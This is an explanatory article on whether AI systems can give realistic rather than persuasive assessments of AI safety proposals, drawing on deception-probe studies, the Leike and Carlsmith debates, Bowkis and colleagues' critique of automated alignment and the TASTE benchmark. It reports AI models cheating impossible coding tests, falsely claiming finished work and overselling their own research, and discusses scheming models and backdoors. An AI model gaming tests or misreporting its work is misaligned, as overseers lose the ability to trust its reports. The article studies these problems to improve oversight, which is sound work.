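# Can AI systems give realistic rather than persuasive assessments of safety proposals?

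## What a realistic assessment of a safety proposal is

AI safety research looks for ways to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it starts as a safety proposal, which can be a plan for a study, a method for training or overseeing a model, or an argument that a finished system is safe to deploy. Colleagues, reviewers or funders used to judge these proposals, but large language models increasingly do so. These models are programs that learn to produce text from a huge body of writing, and companies then train them further to answer requests.

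An assessment is realistic if its verdict matches the proposal's real merits and it states its uncertainty correctly, regardless of who asks or how the proposal is worded. It is persuasive if it moves the reader to its conclusion, whether or not that conclusion is right. A review can be both, but a reader who cannot check the proposal independently will struggle to tell a realistic review from a merely persuasive one.

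### One proposal, two reviews

Suppose a laboratory worries that a future model might lie to its developers. The laboratory proposes to train a deception detector on a small model and then rely on that detector in a much larger one.

The usual detector is a linear probe. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a score for how likely the text is to be deceptive. Researchers fit the weights on examples labeled "honest" or "deceptive". They usually report the probe's quality as an AUROC, which is the chance that a random deceptive example scores higher than a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

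An advocate might write:

> Probes detect deception in small models almost perfectly (AUROC above 0.99) and take almost no compute to run. The method is simple and scales easily. Extending it to the largest systems would give developers early warning of one of their most serious risks.

A realistic assessor might write:

> The probe separates honest from deceptive answers in the small model when an instruction tells the model to lie. The plan includes no test on the larger model or on unprompted lies, and no comparison with a classifier that reads only the text. It is worth running as a study but is not yet a safeguard. The chance that the probe catches most unprompted lies in the larger model is roughly 15%, though the evidence for this estimate is thin.

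The 15% is invented for the example, but a real assessor should commit to a specific number. Most of the advocate's sentences would pass a fact-check. The problem is what the advocate leaves out, starting with what the word "extending" skips over.

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The smallest has 1,152 activations per layer and the largest 5,376, so a probe from the smallest has no weights for most of the largest model's activations and cannot be reused directly. A proposal that involves "relying on the detector" must therefore specify how, perhaps by repeating the recipe with new labelled examples or by learning a translation between the two models' activations. The choice of layer does not carry over either, since the best probe used layer 8 of 26 in the smallest model and layer 33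 of 34 in the next size up. Kumar fitted a new probe for every size, so the AUROCs of 0.998 to 1.000 are evidence for the recipe but do not test transfer from small models to large ones.

A realistic review also checks whether the probe was compared with a classifier that sees only the words. If that classifier does just as well, the activations add nothing. Kumar ran this comparison, and the text-only classifier scored between about 0.48 and 0.56, which favours the probe. A realistic review mentions both this result and the work Kumar cites by Parrack and colleagues, in which the advantage over text-only classifiers was modest.

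Two other findings should lower confidence further. When the largest model wrote in unfamiliar styles, such as pirate speech or slang, Kumar's ordinary probes did no better than chance, though probes trained on varied styles averaged 0.983 on new ones. Also, in 29 to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had ignored the instruction to lie and answered correctly, yet the probe flagged these answers just as well as the real lies. The probe may be detecting the instruction to deceive, which a model lying on its own initiative would never have received.

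Better experiments alone may not settle this. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. A model told to act as a liar, for example, may only be playing a part. They grant that detectors trained on simple cases might generalise to complex ones, as has happened elsewhere in machine learning, but checking this requires the complex cases.

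A realistic assessment also includes the evidence in a proposal's favor. Dismissing the proposal with rhetoric about false security would be as unrealistic as the advocate's case for it. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes score far lower on the smallest model of each family than on larger ones, so a result from a small model could understate how well the method works. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that training fixes for problems such as deception kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is weak support for a detector, since the paper tested fixes, but the review should include it.

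### Is the plan worth doing, is the design sound, does the argument hold?

"Is this a good proposal?" can be a question about priorities. For *TASTE*, a benchmark of AI systems' research judgement, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to mark research plans from 1 to 5 on the problem, the approach and the plan overall. The detector plan would probably do well on the problem and worse on the approach, though experts would not all agree. When Baig and colleagues analysed recorded discussions between researchers who had disagreed, they found that 23% of the disagreements came from different empirical expectations, for instance about how well a technique will generalise, which the detector plan depends on.

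A realistic assessment can also be about experimental design. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines soundness narrowly as whether the proposed experiment can rigorously test a given hypothesis, regardless of whether the hypothesis is novel or turns out to be true. Typical flaws are a poor baseline, test data that has leaked into training, or a metric that does not match the claim. A study that trains and tests its detector on the small model is unsound as a test of a claim about the large one, however carefully the team runs it. The remedy is to hold back the large model, and unfamiliar kinds of lie, until the final test. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) partly follows this approach by training its probes on short true and false statements about the world, then testing them on ten datasets of richer deception.

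The question may also concern a finished safety argument. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls the product of such an argument an overall safety assessment, which combines all the evidence into an estimate of the probability that a system is safe in the sense at issue. In the case the paper considers, "safe" means that the next model is not scheming, or covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The detector is one piece of evidence among many, and the assessor has to work out how the pieces combine. Suppose the detector misses a scheming model 10% of the time, and so does a separate behavioural test. If the misses are independent, both tests miss the model 1% of the time. But if the laboratory developed both on the same role-played lies, they may miss the same models, and the joint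 miss rate could approach 10%. An assessor who assumed independence would then understate that rate by up to a factor of ten, even with the correct miss rate for each test.

Skill at one of these judgements is poor evidence of skill at the others. The detector plan may deserve funding even if its first design is unsound, and a flawless study can address an unimportant question. Agreeing with experts about promising directions requires good intuition about the field, while spotting leaked test data requires close reading. Neither task tests whether an assessor can handle correlated probabilities, which a safety argument depends on. A laboratory that wants to use an AI assessor for deployment decisions therefore needs evidence of how it performs on deployment arguments, not just on research plans.

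### Scoring an assessor

To score an assessor, a tester needs reference labels, which are the answers that count as correct. These labels come from experts, reviewers or experimental results.

Imagine 100 proposals, of which 40 are good and 60 bad. The assessor approves 36 of the good ones and 30 of the bad ones.

- The **false approval rate** is the share of bad proposals that it passes: 30/60, or 50%.
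- **Recall on good proposals** is the share of good proposals that it passes: 36/40, or 90%.
- **Precision** is the share of approved proposals that are in fact good: 36/66, or about 55%.

High recall alone doesn't show that an assessor is good, since one that approves everything scores 100%. Precision depends on the share of proposals that are good as well as on the assessor. If the assessor still approves 90% of good proposals and 50% of bad ones, but only 10 of the 100 proposals are good, it approves 9 good ones and 45 bad ones, and precision falls to 17%. In a field where most ideas fail, most of the proposals that a moderately lenient assessor approves will fail too.

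Assessors can also give probabilities, which need their own measures. **Calibration** is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the predictions turn out true. If an assessor gives 20 proposals an 80% chance of being good and 16 of them are, it is calibrated at that level. If only 10 are, it is overconfident. An assessor can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide which proposals to fund, for example by answering "40%" for every one of the 100 proposals above.

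The **Brier score**, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts, penalises both faults. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 for a good proposal and 0 for a bad one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. A probability of 0.9 that the proposal is good scores 0.01 if it is good and 0.81 if it is bad. Answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25.

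These measures can come apart sharply. Here two assessors judge the same four proposals and approve anything above 0.5:

| | Truth | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | good | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Proposal 2 | good | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Proposal 3 | bad | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Proposal 4 | bad | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| AUROC | | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| False approval rate | | 100% | 0% |
| Precision | | 50% | 100% |
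| Brier score | | 0.225 | 0.095 |

Assessors A and B both rank the proposals perfectly, but A approves every bad one, and its Brier score is barely better than that of a constant answer of 0.5. A has an optimism bias, a tendency to rate bad proposals as good more often than it rates good proposals as bad. A is as useful as B for picking the best of four plans, but it is dangerous for deciding whether any of them is safe to rely on.

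Raising A's cut-off to 0.75 would fix the problem, but only someone who already has the labels would know to choose 0.75. Real assessors rank proposals imperfectly, so a stricter cut-off also rejects good ones, as Ho and colleagues saw when they told models to be harsher. The detector has the same weakness. An AUROC of 0.999 measures ranking, so someone still has to choose the score that triggers an alarm in a model for which they have no labelled lies.

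### What training on human approval rewards

One reason to expect persuasive assessments is how companies train language models. A network first learns to predict the next piece of text. Later, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from many of these choices to predict human preferences. The company then has the language model write answers, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Companies use other signals too, such as whether code passes its tests. But where approval is the only signal, an answer's truth affects training only as far as the people comparing answers can recognise it.

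Bowkis and colleagues argue that this pressure shifts the remaining errors toward those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. For example, suppose a model's drafts contain 50 glaring mistakes and 50 subtle ones, and raters catch 90% of the glaring ones and 10% of the subtle ones. If training removes every mistake the raters catch, 5 glaring mistakes and 45 subtle ones remain. The drafts now have half as many mistakes, but a reviewer with the same catch rates would find only about 9 of the remaining 50, or 18%, compared with 50% of the original 100.

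The detector plan's lack of a text-only baseline is easy to miss. A rater who doesn't think of the baseline will tend to prefer a smoother review that never mentions it. A rater who also wrote the plan has a further reason to prefer praise. Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from Redwood Research, describes related behaviour, in which AI systems oversell their own work and play down its problems.

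The argument shows that there is an incentive to be persuasive, but not how strong it is or whether it makes assessments too favorable or too harsh. Raters who admire severity, for example, would train a model to be persuasively harsh. Experiments are needed to find out how real assessors behave.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Approval is a better guide to truth on some tasks than on others. Bowkis and colleagues use a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, have clear criteria of success on which experts reliably agree. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. People easily recognise buses in pictures, for example, even though nobody can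 specify exactly what makes a picture contain one. The worrying cases are what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is systematically flawed.

The detector proposal mixes all of these. Computing an AUROC is crisp. Deciding whether a role-played lie counts as deception is fuzzy. Predicting whether the detector will hold up in a more capable model is both fuzzy and hard to supervise. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) gives nearly the same case, whether a safety technique still works on smarter models, as an example of a problem that is hard to reduce to a number.

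In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith makes a finer distinction, ranking three kinds of research by how hard they are to evaluate. The easiest is "number-go-up" research, where the evaluator checks whether a metric improved. Normal science, which involves hypotheses, experiments and proofs, is harder, but people have a good record of evaluating it. Conceptual research is the hardest, since the evaluator can do little except think, and people have a much weaker record there. Carlsmith puts a lot of alignment research in the middle category and is fairly hopeful about it.

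In most fields, a wrong answer to a fuzzy question eventually causes a visible failure, and somebody corrects the answer. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead people to deploy a misaligned system before anyone notices the mistake. This also limits the measures above, because a tester can calculate a Brier score over hundreds of research plans but cannot deploy hundreds of dangerous systems to find out which safety arguments were wrong.

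### Why laboratories need assessors now

AI labs are handing more and more safety research to AI systems. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports that during 2025 Claude, Anthropic's model, came to write almost all of his colleagues' research code and do most of the transcript reading. He thinks a human-level automated alignment researcher is in sight. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) says the aim is for safety research to keep pace as AI begins to build itself, and concedes that measuring the success of alignment research is enormously challenging. The pace may pick up further. In *AI #193*, Zvi quotes a warning in Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that the company may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

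Handing work over to AI systems has so far gone best on crisp tasks. The AI researchers that Chen and colleagues built beat methods from 28 experienced humans, but their fixes were tested on public benchmarks, so nobody had to trust the AI researchers' own judgment of what worked. Leike admits to little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, but this worries him less than it worries Bowkis and colleagues. He says that decisions needing research taste take up only a small part of his team's time, and that a laboratory could make up for poor taste by trying many ideas and replicating the interesting results. That answer is fair for choosing among research plans, where a bad choice wastes some computing time, but weaker for assessing a finished safety argument, because replicating a result does not test an assumption that all the replications share.

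AI systems can produce research faster than people can read it carefully, so human reviewers may not be able to judge it all themselves. AI assessors could help, but how much depends partly on whether judging a proposal is easier than writing one. Their mistakes could also compound. In the programme that Bowkis and colleagues describe, each AI model that passes assessment helps to assess its successor. An overly lenient assessment of a detector could therefore let through a model that then helps decide whether the next detector works.

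## The theoretical dispute: is judging a proposal easier than writing one?

Many problems are hard to solve but easy to check. A sudoku, for example, can take half an hour to solve but only a minute to check. If safety proposals are like that, a laboratory can let AI systems write thousands of them and use its experts' limited time to pick out the good ones. If they aren't, the laboratory will have many proposals that look good but won't be able to tell which ones are.

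The dispute was originally about human judges. It also applies to AI assessors because developers often train and test them on human judgements, so the assessors may also miss flaws that people systematically miss.

### Leike's case that checking is easier

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of OpenAI's alignment team, argued that evaluating work is easier than producing it in most fields, and probably in alignment research too. Alignment research is the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Leike thought people only needed to build a "minimal viable product", an AI system that helps them make faster progress on alignment, rather than solve the whole problem themselves. The AI would write most of the research, and people would focus on judging it.

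Leike draws some of his support from computer science. Finding values that make a long logical formula true may require an enormous search, but anyone who has the values can check them in one pass. Most computer scientists believe that a large class of problems has this gap, though nobody has proved it. Leike also points to everyday cases. Football fans can tell which team is ahead without being able to play, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Where buyers can't check quality, as with nutritional supplements, poor products are often widespread.

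Leike's closest evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. When the conference gave the same papers to two separate committees, they still agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, and on accepting the top-rated papers 94% of the time.

The 77% agreement rate is weaker support than it looks. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time, because they would both reject 56.25% of the papers and both accept 6.25%. The reviewers did better than that baseline, but only modestly. The committees could also agree because they share blind spots, so their agreement doesn't prove that the accepted papers were right.

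Leike himself lists exceptions to the claim that judging is easier. When an author is trying to deceive, writing a convincing but false case can be easier than exposing it. A malicious AI could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on, by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss the backdoor. Leike also concedes that if a reviewer can't run code because it might be dangerous, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a hidden flaw. Someone reviewing an argument that a system is safe to deploy is in a similar position, because the decisive test would be to deploy it.

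He also argues that if alignment research is no easier to judge than to do, human researchers are in trouble too, because whoever finds a solution won't be able to convince anyone else to use it. That is true, but the fact that hard evaluation would be bad for everyone is no reason to think that evaluation is easy.

### The objection that people are too easily convinced

The point about convincing others had come up earlier that year in *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a forum thread about Leike's original proposal. One commenter expected the opposite problem, that convincing people would be too easy because they tend to accept informal arguments that look good but contain hidden flaws. Turning the argument into mathematics wouldn't help much, since someone would still have to argue informally that the formal concepts match what people care about. Even reviewers who had learned to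 distrust their first impression would still have to decide when to stop looking for flaws and run the system.

The commenter pointed to the history of philosophy and cryptography. An opponent replied that recognising a good encryption method is clearly easier than inventing one, and that reviewers' frequent mistakes don't change this. The commenter answered that designing AES, a widely used encryption method, may have taken only about 10% of the effort that went into learning what a good encryption method looks like, which included discovering the attacks it has to withstand. Nobody can yet prove that AES is secure.

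Both can be right, because one is about the effort of reviewing a single proposal and the other includes the effort of learning how proposals fail. Reviewing one more encryption method takes little effort now that cryptographers have spent decades learning how such methods fail. Alignment is a young field, and its researchers have done much less of that work. An AI assessor trained on the field's existing reviews would start from the same incomplete list of known failures.

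Another objection in the thread rests on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. If a laboratory rewards an AI for strategies that look promising to a reviewer, it also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. One defender of Leike's approach answered that the size of this problem varies by field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, recognising good work is far easier than producing it, while in some other fields everything depends on complicated judgements. To the defender, alignment seemed to lie somewhere in between. The objector thought this difference was predictable, because evaluation is easy where a field has precise formulations of its central concepts, and alignment has none yet. The defender replied that people can also recognise a good formulation more easily than they can come up with one.

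A third commenter illustrated the worry with invented numbers. Suppose that 2²⁰⁰ possible texts of a certain length are alignment proposals that look promising to a reviewer, and that 2¹⁰⁰ of those would work. A system that picks a promising text at random then has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of finding one that works, which is effectively zero. Choosing texts that look even more promising won't solve this, so something else has to make the system favor proposals that work. More careful review would reduce the number of persuasive texts. One guess in the same discussion is that it would fall from 2³⁰⁰ for a quick judgement during training to 2¹⁵⁰ for an expert who thinks for five years, but bad proposals would still far outnumber good ones.

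The problem with this argument is that it also applies to people. Most of the convincing texts a human researcher could write are wrong too, yet researchers sometimes produce good work because they try to find out what is true and write that down, rather than picking convincing texts at random. We therefore can't learn much about a proposal from the proportion of convincing texts that are wrong unless we know how the author came up with the proposal.

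In the thread, Leike strongly agreed that people will eventually find it very difficult to tell good AI-written proposals from those that only look good. He also separated two versions of his claim. The strong version is that people without AI assistance can recognise good proposals, or at least avoid accepting bad ones, and he thought this was unlikely to be true. He was optimistic about the weaker version, which is that people with AI assistance are better at judging proposals than at writing them. Most of the dispute about AI assessors is therefore about the assistance, for instance whether AI systems that criticise or debate a proposal help the judge.

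### Can more proposals make up for a weak judge?

Leike also argued in the thread that precision matters much more than recall, because a laboratory can make up for poor recall with computing power. An assessor that rejects nine out of ten good proposals wastes a lot of work, but the AI can write ten times as many.

The arithmetic supports him and shows how demanding the condition is. Suppose 1% of proposals are good, and the assessor passes 10% of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, it passes 1 good one and about 10 bad ones, so its precision is about 9%. Precision stays the same with 100,000 proposals, because the assessor then passes 100 times as many of each, or 100 good ones and 990 bad ones. To raise precision to about 91%, it would have to pass only 1 in 10,000 bad proposals while still passing 10% of the good ones.

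Instead of setting a pass mark, a laboratory might take the proposal with the highest score. A simple model shows how good that proposal would be. Each proposal has a true quality Q, and the assessor's score is Q plus an error E, which covers everything that makes the proposal look better or worse than it is. Q and E are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and σ, respectively.

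The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of the score is √(1 + σ²), so the winner's score is on average 2.5 × √(1 + σ²). On average only a fraction 1/(1 + σ²) of a proposal's score reflects quality. Multiplying the two gives

expected quality of the winner = 2.5 / √(1 + σ²)

| Spread of the error (σ) | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality | Chance that the winner's quality is above 2 |
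|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect assessor) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 90% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 38% |
| 3 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 10% |

Only about 2% of proposals have a quality above 2. The weakest assessor therefore picks better than chance, but it also gives the laboratory the highest score in the table, and nine-tenths of that score is error.

Improving the judging takes far less work than writing more proposals. With σ = 3, going from 100 proposals to 10,000 raises the winner's average quality from 0.8 to 1.2, and reaching 1.8 takes about 60 million proposals. Having nine assessors score each of the original 100 proposals also raises it to 1.8 if their errors are independent, because averaging the nine scores cuts the spread of the error from 3 to 1. Averaging doesn't help if all nine make the same errors.

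The model supports Leike in one respect, since selecting on a noisy score never makes the expected result worse than picking at random. But this depends on the model's assumptions. If huge persuasive errors are much more common than a normal distribution allows, they largely determine which proposals score highest, and the winner's quality drops back toward the average as the number of proposals grows. Quality and error may also be linked, in either direction. Leaving out awkward complications makes a plan worse but may make it look better, while a sound idea may be easier to explain.

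The model also treats E as random. But an AI trained against the assessor's scores can learn which flaws the assessor overlooks and produce more of them, so the assessor's errors grow with training. Finally, quality in the model is only relative, so the best of 100 detector plans may still not be good enough to rely on.

### Research that experiments or proofs can check

The size of the error varies with the kind of research. Carlsmith explains that normal science has such a good record because scientists can test ideas against a steady supply of new data and use formal methods such as mathematical proof. Fields struggle where both are weak. Economists often can't run controlled experiments, for example, and physicists have trouble settling theoretical debates that yield no testable predictions.

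Research counts as conceptual in this scheme when neither mathematical checks nor empirical tests help much at the time someone has to judge it, whatever kind of thinking produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't qualify because physicists could check its mathematics and its predictions. The category includes philosophy, long-range forecasting, new threat models and overall safety strategies.

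Carlsmith gives several reasons for optimism about automating alignment research. The AI only needs to match top human experts, and people already judge work at that level. Alignment research also allows unusually good experiments, since researchers can inspect a model's internals as well as its behaviour and run tests at computer speed. Companies that want AI to do biology or physics have to solve similar evaluation problems and will spend heavily on them.

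The most interesting argument is that automated experiments could help people judge conceptual work. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which forms of AI assistance help people find them. They could also keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then ask physicists from other specialities to reproduce those results with the AI's help. If the physicists succeed, that form of assistance works for people who couldn't have judged the research alone.

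Carlsmith also distinguishes between judging an output and judging the process behind it. A detective believes a detailed alibi partly because the story holds together and partly because the suspect probably couldn't have invented so much consistent detail. The same story from a more capable suspect would be weaker evidence. People also rely on knowledge of the process when they review a colleague's proposal, since they usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. They know much less about the process behind an AI system's proposal, so they have to rely more on the text itself.

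One commenter in the thread suggested training an AI to imitate existing alignment research, without rewarding it for reviewers' approval. This would get around the objection that training on flawed human approval can only produce flawed research. The AI would make roughly the same mistakes as human researchers, but its training wouldn't push it to hide them. Carlsmith considers it an open question whether imitation can produce research at the level of the best experts. There may also be too little good alignment research to imitate.

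Carlsmith is least optimistic about assessing conceptual work, where AI assessors would matter most. He expects any adequate safety case to be at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many different experimental results into an accurate estimate of risk. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so whether an AI is "as good as a top expert" depends on which expert is judging.

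AI assessors pose an extra problem when they find no flaws. A reader can check a flaw that an assessor points out, but has nothing specific to check if it finds none. The reader then has to know how often the assessor overlooks the kinds of flaws the proposal might have, which is hard to measure for conceptual work.

### Misleading assessments without any intent to mislead

Bowkis and colleagues start from this weakness. They critique a plan that draws on proposals by Leike, Carlsmith and Joshua Clymer. Under this plan, developers first build AI agents that can do experimental safety work, then confirm that these agents are not scheming. Each generation of agents helps assess the next and hands over more of the research to it, until the agents outperform people at every relevant task.

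The paper concentrates on cases where such a plan fails even though no agent is scheming and everyone believes it has worked. It sets aside cases where a scheming agent sabotages the research, and cases where nobody finds a way to align the next model and people at least know that they have failed.

The argument is that the plan has to produce an overall safety assessment that is calibrated and shows low risk, which requires two judgements that people are bad at. The first is how to infer the property that matters from a measurable stand-in. Researchers can't put a model in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they study honesty tests, probes and smaller models trained to misbehave, and then decide how far the results carry over. The second is how to combine many uncertain results into one probability. If human judgement is systematically wrong on both, the feedback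 that trains the agents will be too, and their research will contain errors that human reviewers are also likely to miss.

Human research contains undetected errors too. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, until the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 forced them to give it up. But there are reasons to expect AI-written research to be worse. One, discussed earlier, is that training for approval favors errors that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues add several more.

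AI agents may make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no person would make them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested could read the name and behave well. A reviewer can understand that mistake once someone points it out. But agents may also make arguments that rely on concepts people can't understand, and human reviewers won't find the errors in those however long they take. Agents also write much faster than people, which puts reviewers under pressure to hurry. Once agents start to propose their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will spread to every later study that optimises for that measure.

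The paper supports this with figures from developers' own reports. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that training leaves some dishonest shortcuts in place when tasks get hard. But the developers caught these cases, and the paper itself says that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, so the figures aren't evidence that AI systems make errors experts can't find. The claim about hidden errors is a forecast, and is inherently hard to test. Some of the reasons for it are also better supported than others. Agents clearly write faster than people can read already, but no one knows yet whether alignment will need arguments that people can't follow.

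*Preparing for Automated Alignment* raises a related worry that early successes may leave little margin for error if the automated research suddenly stops working. An assessor with a good record on today's proposals would encourage the same confidence as those early successes.

### Ten checks that share one assumption

As described earlier, two tests can miss the same models. This problem gets worse as the number of studies grows. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving some evidence that the next model is not scheming. All ten might assume the same theory of why models behave as they do, and if that theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten may be invalid.

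An example with invented numbers illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and each of ten checks has a 20% chance of missing it. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all the checks rest on the same false assumption and therefore all miss the flaw. Otherwise, each check independently has a 15.8% chance of missing it, which keeps its overall miss rate at 20%. The chance that all ten miss the flaw is then about 5%, or 1 in 20.

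| Number of checks | All miss the flaw, if independent | All miss the flaw, with a 5% chance of a shared false assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.0% |

After the third check, more checks of the same kind add almost nothing. Suppose there was initially a 10% chance that the laboratory's model was flawed, and that sound models always pass. After ten passes, an assessor who treats the checks as independent puts the risk at about 1 in 90 million. The correct figure is about 1 in 180, because the checks all rely on the same assumption. Another hundred such checks would leave the risk at about 1 in 180, but one further check that misses 20% of flaws and doesn't rely on that assumption would lower it to about 1 in 900. A realistic assessor should therefore identify what the checks have in common before counting them.

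That advice is hard to follow. Two papers that use the same interpretability technique have an obvious link, but most shared assumptions are not written down. Comparing papers in pairs can also miss links. Suppose papers A and B each have a 50% chance of being wrong, independently, and paper C is wrong exactly when A and B are both wrong or both right. Any two of the three are then independent, but all three are wrong together 25% of the time, compared with 12.5% if they were fully independent. The links can change suddenly, too. If a new model learns to influence its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't do so fails at once.

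Bowkis and colleagues trace shared errors to the agents, the human reviewers and the research process. The agents matter most for AI assessment. Copies of one model have the same weights, and even different models may have learned from similar data or from the same reward model. A laboratory that asks ten copies of a model to review a proposal written by an eleventh may get little more evidence than it would from one review. Using models from several developers should help, though they will still share much of their training text and many of the human biases in it. Human committees also have this problem, so the paper claims only that AI research may add further correlation.

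The paper considers several remedies. Basing an assessment on a few key studies could simplify the links between pieces of evidence, but then someone has to trust the agent that chose the studies. Engineers in other industries sometimes map which pieces of evidence in a safety case depend on which, and this may help where people can identify the links. Debate and similar methods break a hard question into easier ones, but they were designed for answers that fit together like steps in a proof, and a safety assessment has to combine probabilities whose errors are correlated.

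The remaining option is to train agents on tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over to tasks they can't. Bowkis and colleagues disagree with Carlsmith most sharply about this option. Carlsmith suggests training an AI on problems of difficulty 1, testing it on problems of difficulty 2, and using the result to predict its performance on difficulty 3, where nobody can mark the answers. Bowkis and colleagues agree that this research is worth doing, but point out that performance at difficulty 3 stays unmeasured. Someone still has to judge whether the step from 2 to 3 resembles the step from 1 to 2. The detector plan needed the same kind of judgement when it moved from a small model to a large one.

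## Tests against expert researchers' judgements

The usual way to score an assessor on a fuzzy question is to count how often it agrees with experts. For safety proposals, the most direct test is TASTE, which Baig and colleagues published in August 2026. TASTE gives an AI model two research proposals and tests whether it can pick the one an experienced safety researcher preferred. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would be right about 77% of the time.

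How much this gap says about AI assessors depends on where the proposals and the "right" answers came from.

### How Baig and colleagues built TASTE

An AI model wrote all the proposals in the test. Baig and colleagues started with 93 earlier proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, read each one and wrote a question that might have prompted it. One question came from an imagined developer whose defences keep scoring well on a benchmark while new attacks get through in real use. The team then added some questions and discarded others, leaving 45.

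Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 short proposals for each question, in batches of four. An AI grader kept the best of each batch, leaving 20 per question. A model scored each of these by how closely it resembled any of the 93 human proposals. A Claude agent used those scores to pick three varied proposals per question, with some human feedback on variety. Finally, a model expanded and compressed each of the 135 remaining proposals ten times, and an AI judge chose the best version.

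Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety marked the results. Four of them read each question's three proposals and gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (typical AI output) to 5 (an idea worthy of a full-time safety researcher). They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then met in pairs to discuss disagreements and could revise their scores.

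A pair of proposals entered the benchmark only if one researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the reference label. These rules gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team capped each proposal at ten appearances, which left 92 pairs. The two proposals answer different questions in 74 of these pairs and the same question in 18. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels.

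### How often the researchers agreed

Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of a researcher from the other discussion pair 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Among strongly confident judgements after discussion, agreement was 68%.

Discussion alone didn't produce that improvement. Across all confidence levels, agreement was 49% after discussion, slightly lower than before. It rose only for the strongly confident judgements, from 59% to 68%, and each of those figures is based on fewer than 80 comparisons. Discussion may have helped researchers notice which of their judgements were reliable. Averaging the two discussion partners' scores gave 57%, so discussion did at least as much as pooling opinions would have.

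The recordings of the discussions help to explain why agreement was so low. An AI model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique generalises | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
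| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal should answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements come from misreadings, confusing text or gaps in knowledge, and an hour's conversation can often resolve those. If researchers expect different results, they need an experiment to settle the question. Those who weigh criteria differently may never agree, because two researchers can accept all the same facts about a proposal and still disagree about whether novelty matters more than a good chance of finishing.

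The 77% estimate needed a workaround because, when two proposals answered different questions, there was often no second researcher who had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore drew a score for each proposal separately, from someone who hadn't discussed it with the researcher who gave the label, and checked whether the preferred proposal had the higher score. They could do this for 85 pairs after excluding ties.

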